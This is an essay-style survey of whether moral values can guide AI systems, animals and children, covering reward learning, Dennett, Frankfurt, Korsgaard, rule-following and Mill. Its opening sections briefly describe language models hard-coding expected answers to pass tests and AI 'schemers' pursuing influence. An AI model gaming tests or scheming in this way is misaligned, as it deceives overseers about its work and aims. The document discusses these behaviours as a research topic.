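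### What reward does in training

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from a numerical score called its reward. Suppose a company trains a program to set prices and rewards it for charging everyone alike. In each round, a separate routine scores the program's quote, and the training algorithm adjusts the program in response. After many rounds, the company ends the training, switches off the scoring and starts using the program. When the traveller asks for a price, his request triggers the quote. Reward is a structuring cause of the quote because it shaped how the program responds to such requests, but there is no longer any reward for it to receive.

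The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that programs trained with reward usually don't come to value reward itself, though people often describe them as trying to maximise it. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and would also reliably choose reward without completing its task over completing the task without reward. An agent whose task is to eat pizza, for example, would have to prefer the reward without the pizza to the pizza without the reward. A high score in training doesn't show which the agent would prefer if the pizza and the reward always came together. Turner's argument covers model-free policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust an agent's tendencies to act and don't make it plan with a model of its environment.

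When developers reward language models for writing code that passes tests, some models cheat by writing the expected answers into the code instead of solving the problem. These models have found an unintended way to pass the tests, but this doesn't show that they care about the number that the training algorithm receives afterwards.

Different motives can score equally well, so if trained agents don't always pursue reward, it is still unclear what they do pursue. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, some people expect powerful AI systems to pursue reward for its own sake, while others expect a combination of context-specific patterns or an almost arbitrary long-term goal.

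Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), an essay from an AI safety organisation, describes three families of motivation that produce the highest-scoring behaviour. Any of them could explain the pricing program's fair quotes. A "fitness-seeker" wants the influence a system has once people use it, or something closely tied to gaining that influence, such as reward. A "schemer" wants something it could later use influence to bring about. A "kludge" is a mix of other motives that together happen to produce the highest-scoring behaviour. For the pricing program, these might be a liking for round numbers, a habit of repeating the last price and a dislike of exploiting strangers.

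Real moral concern could therefore survive training as part of a kludge, but imperfect scoring puts it at a disadvantage. Suppose the scoring routine sometimes gives extra points for a quote that looks fair but isn't. A program that wants points will learn to make such quotes and will outscore a program that passes them up because it cares about fairness. The more often the routine makes this mistake, the more strongly training favours the program that wants points.

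However, training may not be the final influence on a system's motivations. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that the model leaves out the effect of a system's own reflection and deliberation on its motivations. Reflection allows Sellars's human trainee to start criticising her own training.

A designer might try to avoid these problems by making the reward itself moral. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, argue that a separate reward function can supply a standard for calling an agent's behaviour moral. Whatever the function rewards most then counts as morally best. They illustrate the danger of this approach with "Cake or Death", a toy problem from an earlier paper by David Abel and colleagues. An agent doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake a cake for three people or to kill them. Baking earns 1 point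 if baking is ethical, and killing earns 3 points if killing is ethical. The agent can also ask a companion which is ethical.

If both possibilities are equally likely, asking carries no penalty and the wrong choice earns 0 points, asking first earns 2 points on average. Killing immediately earns 1.5 and baking immediately earns 0.5. The best policy is to ask and then do what the answer indicates, which Abel and colleagues consider sensible. Knoks and Slavkovik observe that, by this standard, killing three people is the morally best act whenever the answer is "kill".

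Knoks and Slavkovik also doubt that a reward can serve as a moral reason. Promises and harms are different kinds of reason, whereas rewards are numbers that can always be added together. An agent that has learned only from rewards may have no better justification for its conduct than "it maximized the reward", which they call uninformative.

### The objection that the values are the designer's

In "Cake or Death", the designers decided what would count as ethical, and the agent only had to find out what that was. Many critics think something similar is true of every machine that people program to be moral. Suppose an engineer programs a robot never to harm a human being, and it never does. The engineer chose the rule because they understood that harm is bad, but the robot merely executes it. If conduct is moral because of the agent's reasons for acting, the only moral reasons here are the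 engineer's.

The philosophers Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä make a stronger claim, which Gudmunsen (2023) examines at length in *Artificial Moral Agency*. They hold that robots would not be moral agents even if engineers gave them every capacity that moral agency requires, because other agents would have designed their character. Unlike the complaint that the harmless robot doesn't understand harm, this objection would apply even to a robot that did.

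Human values have origins too, which is a problem for the objection that values produced by evolution or training aren't the agent's own. Natural selection gave people many of their emotional responses, and parents and teachers correct children long before the children can understand why. The shopkeeper's daughter didn't choose to grow up with an honest father. But if she comes to see why it is unfair to exploit a stranger's ignorance, and charges the traveller the usual price for that reason, it would be odd to insist that the reason is still her father's.

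A defender of Hakli and Mäkelä could reply that evolution isn't a designer, and Gudmunsen accepts this. The function of a frog's long tongue is to catch flies, though nobody intended it to be. This reply works for natural selection but not for upbringing, because parents do intend to shape their children.

Some thought experiments suggest that intentionally shaping people can undermine their responsibility for what they do. In one by the philosopher Alfred Mele, a dean wants Beth to work as hard as her colleague Ann, and scientists replace Beth's values with copies of Ann's. Beth now works hard and fully endorses doing so. In another, Diana creates a zygote, knowing that it will grow into a man who in thirty years will deliberate rationally and then do exactly what she wants. Many people feel that neither Beth nor the man is responsible for these actions.

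Harry Frankfurt and Gary Watson deny that these histories matter. Frankfurt thinks a person who identifies with what moves him to act is responsible for what he does, however he came to identify with it. Watson can't see why control by another agent should undermine freedom if determination by the natural world does not.

Gudmunsen thinks that history does matter, and proposes a condition that could separate Diana from an ordinary parent. An agent isn't autonomous over an action if the action's "causal source" is something that another agent did. The causal source is roughly the earlier factor that the action depends on most reliably when other circumstances vary. If Diana had wanted a different act, she would have made a different zygote and got that act instead. What a daughter does at forty usually depends much less reliably on her father's lessons.

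Gudmunsen argues that most designed machines would fail this condition, but that a machine could pass if evolutionary forces were the causal source of its actions. The condition is harder to apply to a language model, because its developers choose how to train it, but it also learns from the writing of many people who weren't trying to produce it.

Even if Gudmunsen is right, the condition determines whether an agent is autonomous and responsible, not whether moral values guide it. After the scientists change Beth's values, she works late partly because she now values the work, though she may deserve no credit for it. If the scientists had given her a concern for strangers, that concern could guide her too.

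To show that moral values don't guide a designed machine, the objector therefore has to add something about how the machine works now. Suppose the harmless robot avoids every action on a list of harmful ones. It would avoid harmless actions just as carefully if somebody listed those instead, and it wouldn't avoid a newly invented way of hurting people until the engineer added it to the list. The robot depends on the engineer's understanding to deal with each new kind of harm. That is a good reason to deny that a concern about harm guides it, and the reason would be just as good if the robot and its list had evolved.

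The same argument doesn't work against a machine that can recognise new harms without the engineer's help. It is also weaker against a machine that starts with its designer's values and revises them by its own reasoning, as people sometimes do when they question what their parents taught them, because the designer might not foresee or share the values the machine ends up with.

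## What it takes for moral values to guide behaviour

A robot that avoids only the harms on its engineer's list is not guided by a concern about harm, but philosophers disagree about what it would need to be guided by one. On the most lenient view, it is enough that we can predict what the robot does by assuming it has that concern. Some stricter views require an internal state that ranks the robot's options. Others require sensitivity to whatever makes an act harmful, or the ability to examine its own motives and approve of them.

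Five examples of helping show how far these views differ. The food-sharing robot gives up points to its group when its sensors register a nearby object and a white wall. A dog comes over and rests its head on its owner's knee when she is crying. A two-year-old gives her brother one of her sweets because he dropped his. A man at a railway station sees a woman struggling to get a pushchair up the steps and takes hold of the other end before thinking about it. A shop's refund program checks every reply it drafts against a written code that includes the rule "never deceive a customer".

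### Values as patterns that predict behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held the most lenient view. His *True Believers* (1981) distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. A physicist could predict what an alarm clock will do from its materials and the laws of nature. Most people assume that it works as its makers intended and expect it to ring at the set time. We usually predict what a person will do by supposing that she is rational, working out what she ought to believe and want in her situation, and expecting her to do whatever would get her what she wants. Dennett calls this the intentional stance.

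He claims that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively in this way really has beliefs and desires, and that there is nothing more to having them. He is writing about beliefs and desires in general, but we can treat a moral value as a lasting desire, such as the desire that nobody be cheated. Suppose one observer thinks a shopkeeper values fairness and another thinks he values only profit, so they predict different prices for the traveller. On this view, if the first observer keeps getting such cases right, the shopkeeper values fairness, and no fact beyond what he does and would do could show otherwise.

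Dennett argues that patterns in behaviour can be real whether or not anyone looks for them, so this view need not imply that values exist only in the eye of the beholder. He imagines Martians who can predict a stockbroker's every movement from physics alone, including exactly how his finger will move when he telephones an order for shares. But unless they see that he is ordering shares, they will miss a real pattern: quite different movements would have had the same effect on the market.

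The intentional stance is also justified only when it helps us predict more than we already could. Dennett's example is a lectern that is said to want to stay at the centre of the civilised world and to believe that it is already there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but everyone knew that already, so Dennett sees no reason to credit the lectern with the desire.

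A thermostat is harder to exclude from the things that have beliefs. It turns off the boiler when the room is warm enough, as it would if it wanted a certain temperature and believed the room had reached it. Dennett accepts that it has a few very thin beliefs. They are hardly about heat, since the same device could control the water level in a tank if attached to different equipment. He then imagines giving it an eye that can recognise shivering people, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel. Each addition makes the device harder to use for anything except heating rooms, and its states become more definitely about heat. Dennett thinks there is "no magic moment" in this series when real belief begins.

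The sharing robot is close to the thermostat's end of the spectrum. If someone connected its third output to a lamp, the network would work just as before, so very little makes that output about food or other robots. The description "it wants its relatives to do well" also wrongly predicts that the robot would stop sharing if the benefit to them became too small, whereas "it shares at white walls" predicts all of its sharing correctly.

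In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), the philosopher Jonathan Bennett thinks that Dennett should exclude the thermostat altogether. He proposes a "unity condition", which says that we may explain behaviour by beliefs and desires only if they unite episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. A sea creature might wave its tentacles and bring them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. The chemical explains every episode, so we need not mention a desire for food. Another animal might get food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells. These episodes share only that the animal could get food and did something likely to get it, so a desire for food explains something that a list of triggers would leave out.

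This is probably the best reply to the objection that lenient accounts attribute beliefs and desires to thermostats, and it also gives a useful test for the dog. If the dog walks up to anything that makes a sobbing noise, including a radio, "it approaches sobbing" is enough to explain its behaviour. If it sometimes leans against its owner, sometimes brings her a toy and sometimes fetches her husband, and these actions have nothing in common except that they tend to calm her down, there is good reason to say that it wants her to feel better. Bennett admits that this makes having beliefs and desires a matter of degree, but he points out that some things can still have none.

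Bennett's condition leaves open what happens inside the dog. Dennett separates the claim that behaviour shows a real pattern from the claim that a similar pattern in the brain produces it. He thinks some version of the second claim is probably true, but that nothing guarantees it. So on his account, an agent could have a value even if no particular part of the agent corresponded to it. This is hard to reconcile with Quine's view that guiding is a matter of cause and effect.

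### Values as rankings that motivate choice

Functional accounts require something in the agent that functions as a value. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (Swoboda and Lauwaert, 2024) describes a value as something that ranks states of affairs by how desirable they are and motivates the agent to bring about the better ones. For example, a customer may be able to slip an expensive book into his bag without anyone noticing. If he is honest, his honesty ranks leaving without the book above stealing it, and he leaves without it.

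A cash machine always shows customers their correct balance because its makers instructed it to display the figure in the account, not because it ranks its options morally. The philosopher James Moor calls machines like this implicit ethical agents. An explicit ethical agent has an internal model that ranks its options morally, and a full ethical agent also has human qualities such as consciousness and intentionality. Swoboda and Lauwaert argue that some existing programs are explicit ethical agents, and leave open whether machines could ever be full ones.

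Their main example is the "artificial conscience" that Alexander Pan and colleagues tested in 2023. A program learns to play text-based adventure games by reinforcement learning and estimates how much reward each available action will bring. A separate language model, trained on people's everyday moral judgements, scores how immoral each action is from a description of it. The higher the score, the more the program lowers its estimate for that action.

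In Swoboda and Lauwaert's illustration, putting the book back has an immorality score of −1 and smuggling it out has a score of +2. Suppose the program estimates 4 points for putting it back and 5 for smuggling it out, then subtracts the immorality scores. The estimates become 4 − (−1) = 5 and 5 − 2 = 3, so it puts the book back. Without the conscience, it would have stolen the book. The moral score is therefore one of the causes of the honest act, whereas no moral score affects what the cash machine does.

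Pan and colleagues used 134 games in which they had labelled harmful and dishonest actions. The program with the conscience behaved better than the one without it in ten of thirteen categories, but worse on deception, betrayal and trespassing. Swoboda and Lauwaert suggest that it may have done worse on deception because its training examples didn't clearly label white lies and lies of omission as immoral.

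The refund program qualifies on this account if its code affects which replies it sends. The man at the station qualifies too, because a ranking doesn't have to be conscious. A two-year-old and a dog may well prefer other people to be happy, and can act on that preference. The sharing robot doesn't qualify, because nothing in its 33 weights compares a state where the others have food with one where they don't.

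But a ranking can put the right act on top for the wrong reason. If Swoboda and Lauwaert are right about the white lies, the artificial conscience learned which actions people had labelled immoral, not what is wrong with deceiving someone. It also judges an action from a short description, so it might score the same theft differently if the description made it sound like borrowing. The ranking would still help cause the program's behaviour, but it might have little to do with honesty.

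### Acting on what makes the act right

On reasons-responsive accounts, a moral value guides an agent if the agent acts because of the facts that make the act right, and would act differently if those facts were different. One such fact is that the woman can't lift the pushchair by herself. The agent doesn't have to describe these facts in moral terms.

The man at the station never thinks "I ought to help". But he would let go if the woman told him she could manage, and he wouldn't have taken hold if she had been resting rather than struggling. Her need controls what he does, so his help is as good an example of moral guidance as any.

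In *Moral Agency*, Nailer (2022) develops an account of this kind from the work of the philosopher Nomy Arpaly, who thinks people such as Huckleberry Finn can act for moral reasons without recognising them as moral. On Nailer's account, a basic moral agent must be able to have desires about the welfare or autonomy of others, or about fairness to them. He argues that all of these concern other people's mental states. A creature whose only desires were about its own body or where objects are could not be moved by a moral reason.

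To find out who qualifies, Nailer uses the psychologist Josef Perner's work on how children represent the world. He argues that desires about other minds require "secondary representation", which goes beyond tracking how things currently are. Two signs of this ability are pretend play and recognising oneself in a mirror. Children develop it at about 18 months, and Nailer tentatively concludes that only a few other species have it. The two-year-old with the sweets is therefore probably a basic moral agent.

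Nailer distinguishes this from the ability to use moral reasons to justify one's actions and improve one's character. The latter requires beliefs about which actions are desirable and an understanding of reasons as reasons. He thinks it develops only in humans, and no earlier than about age three and a half. He reserves "guidance" for this later ability. Quine's causal definition allows a broader sense of guidance, in which the two-year-old is already guided by her brother's unhappiness if it moves her to share.

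The philosopher Mark Rowlands would extend moral motivation to more animals. In *Can Animals Be Moral?* (2012), he argues that some animals act from emotions such as compassion, and that these emotions can be moral reasons for what they do. A dog that is distressed by its owner's crying doesn't have to think that suffering is bad. Its distress is a moral emotion if it reliably responds to the owner's suffering, which really is bad, so that we can assess the distress as fitting or misplaced. Rowlands calls such an animal a moral subject rather than a moral agent, because he thinks agents are responsible for what they do and he doesn't hold the dog responsible.

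Nailer's requirement would probably exclude the dog, since dogs generally don't show that they recognise themselves in mirrors. He and Rowlands disagree about whether an animal can respond to suffering without representing it as someone else's mental state. Rowlands has to claim more than that the dog responds to a cue that usually accompanies suffering. André and Nolfi's robots helped stuck partners that had turned blue, but they would presumably also have approached a blue partner that was moving freely.

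But people also depend on cues. The man at the station could mistake an actor in a film scene for a woman in difficulty, but he can notice the camera and put the pushchair down. Bennett's unity condition suggests a way to judge whether the dog is responding to the suffering itself. The case is stronger the more kinds of evidence of suffering the dog responds to, and the more readily it stops when one of them turns out to be misleading.

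The refund program does badly here because it responds to its code. If someone replaced "never deceive a customer" with "always deceive a customer", it would enforce the new rule just as strictly. It could still be responsive to reasons in a limited way if it had to work out what a customer would be led to believe, but the customer's interests would not be why it checked whether that belief was false.

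One difficulty for these accounts is that people disagree about which facts make an act right. Nailer tries to stay neutral by including welfare, autonomy and fairness. Someone who thinks divine commands make acts right would classify the God-fearing shopkeeper differently from someone who thinks fairness does. Observers therefore can't apply these accounts without taking a position on morality.

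### Endorsing one's own motives

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt argues that persons differ from other creatures that have desires and make choices because persons care about which of their desires move them. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a person's will is the first-order desire that moves them to act. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug, to understand his patients, without wanting to take any. This is a second-order desire, a desire to have a desire. He would have a second-order volition only if he wanted the craving to be his will.

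Frankfurt calls a creature without second-order volitions a wanton. He compares two addicts who both take the drug. One hates his addiction and wants to act on his desire to stop. The other is a wanton, who may also have conflicting desires but has no preference about which one he acts on. The wanton may still be good at reasoning about how to get the drug. Frankfurt regards all non-human animals, young children and some adults as wantons.

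Second-order volitions don't have to be moral, as Frankfurt acknowledges, and a miser could wholeheartedly want greed to determine what he does. An endorsement account of moral guidance therefore has to add a moral condition to Frankfurt's. A concern for others must move the agent, and the agent must want it to.

In *Fellow Creatures* (2004), the philosopher Christine Korsgaard draws a similar line but gives other animals more credit. She follows Kant in thinking that every action involves an incentive and a principle. The incentive is something the agent perceives as attractive, dangerous and so on, and the principle determines what the agent does about it. A cat whose principle is to chase small scurrying creatures sees a mouse as something to be chased. Korsgaard insists that the chase is more than a movement with a mental cause. The smell of a pie can make a person salivate or go to the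 kitchen, but she treats the smell as calling for a response only when she goes to the kitchen.

Animals can also learn new principles. A puppy that has met a porcupine learns to see porcupines as things to avoid. But Korsgaard believes only humans are aware that the grounds of their actions are grounds. A dog is aware that its owner is distressed and that the distress calls for comfort. A person can also be aware that the distress is inclining her to offer comfort, and can ask herself whether she should.

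Korsgaard (2010), in *Reflections on the Evolution of Morality*, uses the term "normative self-government" for the capacity to be moved by the thought that one ought to do something. She argues that this capacity belongs to the form of moral motivation and not just its content. The philosopher Emilian Mihailov explains that she is criticising theories that define morality by characteristic outcomes such as helping and sharing. Two creatures could have the same desire to help, but only one of them might be able to ask whether to act on it.

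A written code can't replace this capacity. *Reassessing the foundation of Korsgaard's approach to ethics* describes Korsgaard's example of Harriet Smith, a character in Jane Austen's *Emma* who lets her friend Emma guide her instead of following her own principles. According to Korsgaard, Harriet doesn't act autonomously. The refund program doesn't either, but Harriet, unlike the program, could start to wonder whether Emma is right.

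One objection is that the man at the station didn't ask himself whether he approved of his concern for the woman. If moral guidance requires that, his kindness wasn't morally guided, although many people would admire it more for being spontaneous. Korsgaard can reply that he only needs the ability to reflect. Frankfurt's later paper *The Problem of Action* (1978) describes a driver who lets his car coast downhill without touching the controls, because he is satisfied with its speed and direction. He is still guiding the car, since he is ready to step in. The man's values could guide his kindness in the same way, because they would lead him to stop if, for example, he noticed that he was helping someone steal the pushchair.

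This allows spontaneous kindness to count as moral, but it also changes what endorsement explains. The woman's need moved the man, and his readiness to reconsider had no effect on this occasion. It seems more accurate to say that his concern guided the help and that endorsement gave him an extra kind of control over that concern. The two-year-old lacks this control, but something moral may still have moved her.

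A deeper objection is that endorsements are also states that the agent just has. Teaching notes on Frankfurt from Pomona College ask why anyone should stop at second-order volitions and not go on to desires about them. Rowlands makes a similar argument against the idea that reflection creates control. If a dog's desires control it, a person's thoughts about her desires could control her too, and thinking about those thoughts won't give her control. Frankfurt's reply in the 1971 paper is that someone can identify with a desire so decisively that no question remains about the higher orders. That ends the series, but it doesn't explain why a decisive commitment should have an authority that the dog's wholehearted concern for its owner lacks.

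The verdicts on the five helpers depend partly on details of each case:

| Helper | Prediction | Ranking | Responsiveness to reasons | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing robot | No more than a thermostat | No | No, it responds to a wall | No |
| Comforting dog | Yes, if its comforting is varied enough | Yes, if it prefers her to be calm | Yes for Rowlands, probably not for Nailer | No |
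| Two-year-old | Yes | Yes | Yes, if her brother's unhappiness moves her | Not yet |
| Man at the station | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if readiness to reflect is enough |
| Refund program | Yes, if the value predicts its replies | Yes | Little, it mostly responds to its code | No |

Some of these disagreements are about what "moral" means. *Morality and Rationality*, an article on whether only humans are moral, notes that a definition based on social norms of behaviour includes other animals, while one based on the normative force of rationality probably excludes them.

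### How a wanton might come to endorse its reasoning

Frankfurt's division leaves open how a wanton could become something else, as young children presumably do. In April 2026 the researcher Michele Campolo published a model of how this might happen. In this model, several forces, such as reflexes, habits and emotions, act on a wanton. Each force is a list of numbers, one for each available action, that show how strongly it pushes towards that action. The wanton adds up the lists and takes the action with the highest total.

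One of the forces is the wanton's view of what is worth doing, which reasoning can change. Suppose a hungry wanton can eat, comfort a companion or stay still. For these options, in that order, hunger contributes (5, 0, 1), habit contributes (1, 1, 2), and its view of what is worth doing contributes (0, 4, 0). The total is (6, 5, 3), so it eats. If reasoning about its companion's state raises the last contribution to (0, 7, 0), the total becomes (6, 8, 3), and it comforts its companion.

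In Campolo's terms, reasoning is now the main cause of the behaviour. Without reasoning, the creature would have eaten, whereas removing hunger or habit would not have stopped it from comforting its companion. But the creature is still a wanton, because it has no preference about which of these forces should determine what it does.

The change comes when the creature reasons about itself. It notices that different forces push it in different directions, and that it would act differently if it reasoned differently. It asks whether it could be wrong about what is worth doing. To answer, it uses methods it learned from solving ordinary problems, such as noticing when it is uncertain and thinking for longer when that helps. It compares acting as it does now with doing what seems most worthwhile when judged by reliable methods, and concludes that the second is more worth doing. It now prefers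 to be moved by one force rather than the others, which amounts to a second-order volition. It also judges general reasoning to be a reliable way of finding out what is worth doing, so it endorses its own reasoning if that seems good enough.

The model is a useful attempt to explain endorsement without starting from a creature that already has it, but several assumptions carry much of the weight:

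- Campolo takes it for granted here that, with enough knowledge and reasoning, agents of a certain class would agree about what matters, that they would include reducing suffering and promoting wellbeing, and that the wanton belongs to this class. Campolo has argued for this elsewhere. It conflicts with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal.
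- The model contains no formal account of how the wanton learns to reason or how its reasoning changes what seems worth doing.
- Key comparisons rest on what Campolo expects the wanton's learned methods to favour. For example, Campolo's intuition is that it would rather keep reasoning than give it up in the hope of finding something more reliable.
- Nothing shows that preferring to be moved by reasoning would make reasoning strong enough to win. Frankfurt's unwilling addict has exactly this sort of preference and takes the drug anyway.

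The convergence assumption matters most because reflection explains how the creature stops being a wanton, but not why it becomes moral. If the wanton had concluded that collecting stamps was the most worthwhile thing in the world, it could have gone through nearly all the same steps and come to endorse its own reasoning about stamps. Campolo replies that the model needs to be only approximately right to help people design moral machines, and that it describes some humans reasonably well, especially moral philosophers. It may describe them well, but moral philosophers still disagree about what matters, despite reflecting on it professionally.

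### When a value causes the act by the wrong route

A value can cause the right act without guiding it. Donald Davidson's *Freedom to Act* (1973) gives the standard example of the general problem, which philosophers call the problem of deviant causal chains. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and realises that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement that would satisfy the desire, but he didn't let the man go intentionally.

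A good motive can cause a good outcome by accident. Suppose a woman on a jetty sees a child struggling in the water. She is so anxious to save him that her hands shake, and she knocks a lifebelt off its hook. It happens to land beside him and he grabs it. Her concern caused the rescue, and the outcome fits the rule "save drowning children", but she saved him by accident. The same can happen with a machine. Suppose an artificial conscience takes so long to score the theft of a book that the owner returns before the program can act. Scoring the theft helped prevent it by causing a delay, not by making theft rank lower than leaving the book alone.

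These cases show that a value can help cause an act without guiding it. The most promising reply is that the value must also control the act's details. If the child had been three metres further left, a woman throwing the lifebelt would have thrown it further left, but her shaking hands would have knocked it to the same place. In *Holistic Explanation* (1979), the philosopher Christopher Peacocke proposed roughly this condition, requiring that differences in what the agent intends explain corresponding differences in what the agent does. The man at the station easily meets it, because he lifts the pushchair higher where the steps are steeper and slows down when the woman does.

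Reasons-responsive accounts can easily include such a condition, since they already require the act to change when the relevant facts change. But the condition doesn't solve the whole problem. If a neurosurgeon reads a patient's intentions and decides each time to stimulate the nerves that produce the intended movement, the movements match the intentions in every detail, but it is unclear whether the patient or the surgeon is acting. Ruling out routes that pass through another person's decisions would deal with this case, though it needs its own justification. Such cases are much rarer than accidents like the one on the jetty.

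### Rules that need interpreting

Another problem with the refund program is that its value is a written rule. Suppose a customer asks whether a jacket is waterproof. It isn't, but the program drafts the true reply "Many of our customers wear it in the rain". Whether this breaks the rule "never deceive a customer" depends on what counts as deceiving. The shop can add a rule against misleading people with true statements, but the program might then describe the jacket's colours instead of answering, and the shop would need another rule about leaving questions unanswered.

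Badea and Artus (2021), in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, argue that interpreting rules could go on for ever. They draw on Wittgenstein's claim that no rule can contain the criteria for its own application, so each rule needs another to interpret it, as in Kripke's puzzle about addition. Plato had already noticed problems with simple moral rules. In the *Republic*, Socrates asks whether a man who has borrowed a friend's weapon should return it and tell him the truth if the friend has since gone mad and demands it back.

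Badea and Artus use American football to illustrate the problem. Players once linked arms in a V-shaped formation called the flying wedge and charged down the field in front of the ball carrier. The rules allowed this, but it was dangerous and made the game a contest of brute strength, so the rule-makers banned it. The idea that football should reward skill and flair was not in the rules. Badea and Artus conclude that values outside the rules guide how people apply and revise the rules, and that nobody can turn these values into further rules. They suggest teaching machines with examples as well as instructions.

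Examples don't end the regress by themselves. The sums a girl has already done fit both addition and quus, and the replies a shop has approved would fit many ideas of honesty. A value wouldn't end the regress either if it were just another statement the program had to interpret.

Wittgenstein's own reply was that following a rule can't always involve interpreting it. Hintikka traces how he arrived at this view in *The Rule-Following Problem Problem and Its Solution*. Wittgenstein first thought that an expression of the rule had to play a part in following it, as a colour chart would for people who could use colour words only by comparing things with the chart. But he never managed to explain how such an expression guides anyone. In his later work, he says that people follow a signpost because they have been trained to react to it in a particular way, and that their reaction counts as following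 the signpost only where there is a regular custom of using signposts.

Hintikka thinks Wittgenstein gave up too soon, because there is a difference between acting in accordance with a rule and knowing which rule it is. A scientist can draw a curve through all her measurements and still not know what mathematical function it represents. But even someone who knows the function has to be able to apply it, and Wittgenstein's answer explains why this ability doesn't require another formula.

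Training and custom could do the same for a program. If customers and staff correct its misleading replies, and it learns to avoid new ones that nobody has listed, it may come to apply the rule against deception much as an honest assistant does. The written code would then matter about as much as the signpost does to a practised walker. The regress applies equally to people who examine their principles. Someone who asks herself whether she ought to help must still see that the woman on the steps needs help, and eventually she must see it without consulting a rule, as the man with the pushchair did.

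## What the classification settles about the action and the agent

Suppose the man at the station had helped with the pushchair only because he hoped for a tip. The woman would still have reached the top of the steps, and the nineteenth-century British philosopher John Stuart Mill would have said that the man did right. Mill writes in *Utilitarianism* that someone who saves another person from drowning does what is morally right, whether he acts from duty or hopes to be paid. He thought that motives matter a great deal to the worth of the agent but don't affect the morality of the action.

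### When effects settle whether an act is right

Mill held that actions are right in so far as they tend to promote happiness. If so, an observer could in principle tell whether an act was right without knowing its motive, but would need a much fuller record than most functional classifications use. Suppose a lifeguard risks her life to save a man far out at sea, and on the way swims past three drowning children whom she could easily have reached. Her act meets the criterion "helps others at a cost to oneself", but a utilitarian would say she should have saved the children. The criterion covers only what happened to her and the man, whereas a utilitarian considers everyone affected and what else she could have done. The biological definition of altruism is even further from a test of rightness, because it counts offspring instead of happiness.

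The clergyman John Llewelyn Davies put a harder case to Mill. A tyrant's enemy jumps into the sea to escape, and the tyrant pulls him out in order to torture him. Davies doubted that anyone should call this rescue morally right. Mill answered in a footnote that the morality of an action depends entirely on the intention, by which he meant what the agent wills to do. The motive, which is the feeling that makes him will it, affects the morality of the act only if it changes what he does. A rescuer who hopes for payment and a rescuer who acts from duty both intend to get the swimmer safely ashore. The tyrant intends to torture his enemy, and pulling him out is only the first step.

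Anyone who watched long enough would usually find this out, because the torture would follow. But suppose the tyrant dies on the beach and his enemy walks home. The effects are then as good as those of any other rescue. If the morality of the act depends on the intention, as Mill says, the tyrant still did wrong, but nobody could tell that from the effects.

Lying promises raise the same difficulty. Suppose two men each borrow £100 from the same woman and promise, in the same words, to repay her in a month. One means to keep his promise, but his house burns down and he can't. The other plans to leave town with the money, but the police stop him on the way and she gets it all back. She loses money only to the honest man. Most people would still say that only the liar wronged her, and that he did so as soon as he made the promise.

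A utilitarian can reasonably reply that the lie was wrong because promises like it usually lead to losses. But the liar's promise was likely to lead to a loss only because he didn't intend to keep it, so an observer applying the utilitarian test has to know what he intended.

In discrimination, the agent's reasons seem to change the act itself. A landlord who turns down an applicant for a flat because somebody else applied first does nothing wrong. If he turns her down because of her race, he wrongs her, even though she gets the same letter and no flat either way. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon thinks that an agent's reasons usually don't determine whether an act is permissible, but in *Moral Dimensions* (2008) he accepts that they sometimes do, and discusses discrimination as an example.

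However, people also use "discrimination" for a pattern of effects. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the United States Supreme Court considered a power company that required a high-school diploma and minimum test scores for its better jobs. These requirements kept out far more Black workers than white ones, and the company hadn't shown that they measured the ability to do the work. The Court held that good intentions did not make them lawful. A landlord's records might be enough to show discrimination in this sense, but if discrimination depends on his reasons, the records would only be evidence about those reasons.

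Whether an act is right can depend on the agent's intentions or reasons even if no moral value guides the agent. A borrower who means to repay only because he fears the courts still makes an honest promise. A landlord who takes the first applicant because it saves him trouble doesn't discriminate.

### Credit for doing right

Moral worth is the credit an agent deserves for a right act, given why the agent did it. On most views, Mill's paid rescuer deserves none, because he acted for the money, and the rescue was right because it saved the swimmer's life. If somebody had offered him more to stay on the beach, he would have stayed, so he did the right thing only because it happened to pay. Kant makes a similar complaint about the shopkeeper who treats customers honestly out of self-interest.

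Being paid to do something is different from doing it for the pay. A salaried lifeguard may dive in because a child is drowning, without ever thinking about her wages. One who does dive in for the money can still deserve another kind of credit, for his courage or strong swimming.

Philosophers disagree about what a better motive must be like, and their favourite test case is Mark Twain's novel *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck, a white boy in the slave-owning South, is travelling on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck believes, as his society has taught him, that helping Jim amounts to stealing from Jim's owner. His conscience troubles him, and he sets off in a canoe to report Jim. When two armed men looking for runaways ask whether the man on his raft is white or black, Huck finds that he can't give Jim up. He says the man is white and lets them think there is smallpox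 on board. Afterwards he feels that he has done wrong.

Jonathan Bennett, who proposed the unity condition for beliefs and desires, reads Huck's refusal to betray Jim as a victory of sympathy over a bad morality. Nomy Arpaly thinks this gives Huck too little credit. During the journey, Huck has talked with Jim about Jim's hopes and fears, and has even apologised for playing a cruel trick on him, which no one in Huck's society would expect a white boy to do. Arpaly argues that Huck can't betray Jim because he has come to see him as a person like himself, although he never puts this into words. It is also right to protect Jim because he is a person. On Arpaly's account, agents deserve praise for a right act when they do it for the reasons that make it right. Huck meets this condition, and his false belief that he is doing wrong doesn't count against him.

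Julia Markovits defends a similar view in *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2010). An act has moral worth if the agent's motivating reasons match the reasons that justify it. Only what the agent cares about for its own sake counts toward the match. The paid rescuer wants the swimmer to live, but only as a means to the reward, so his reasons don't match.

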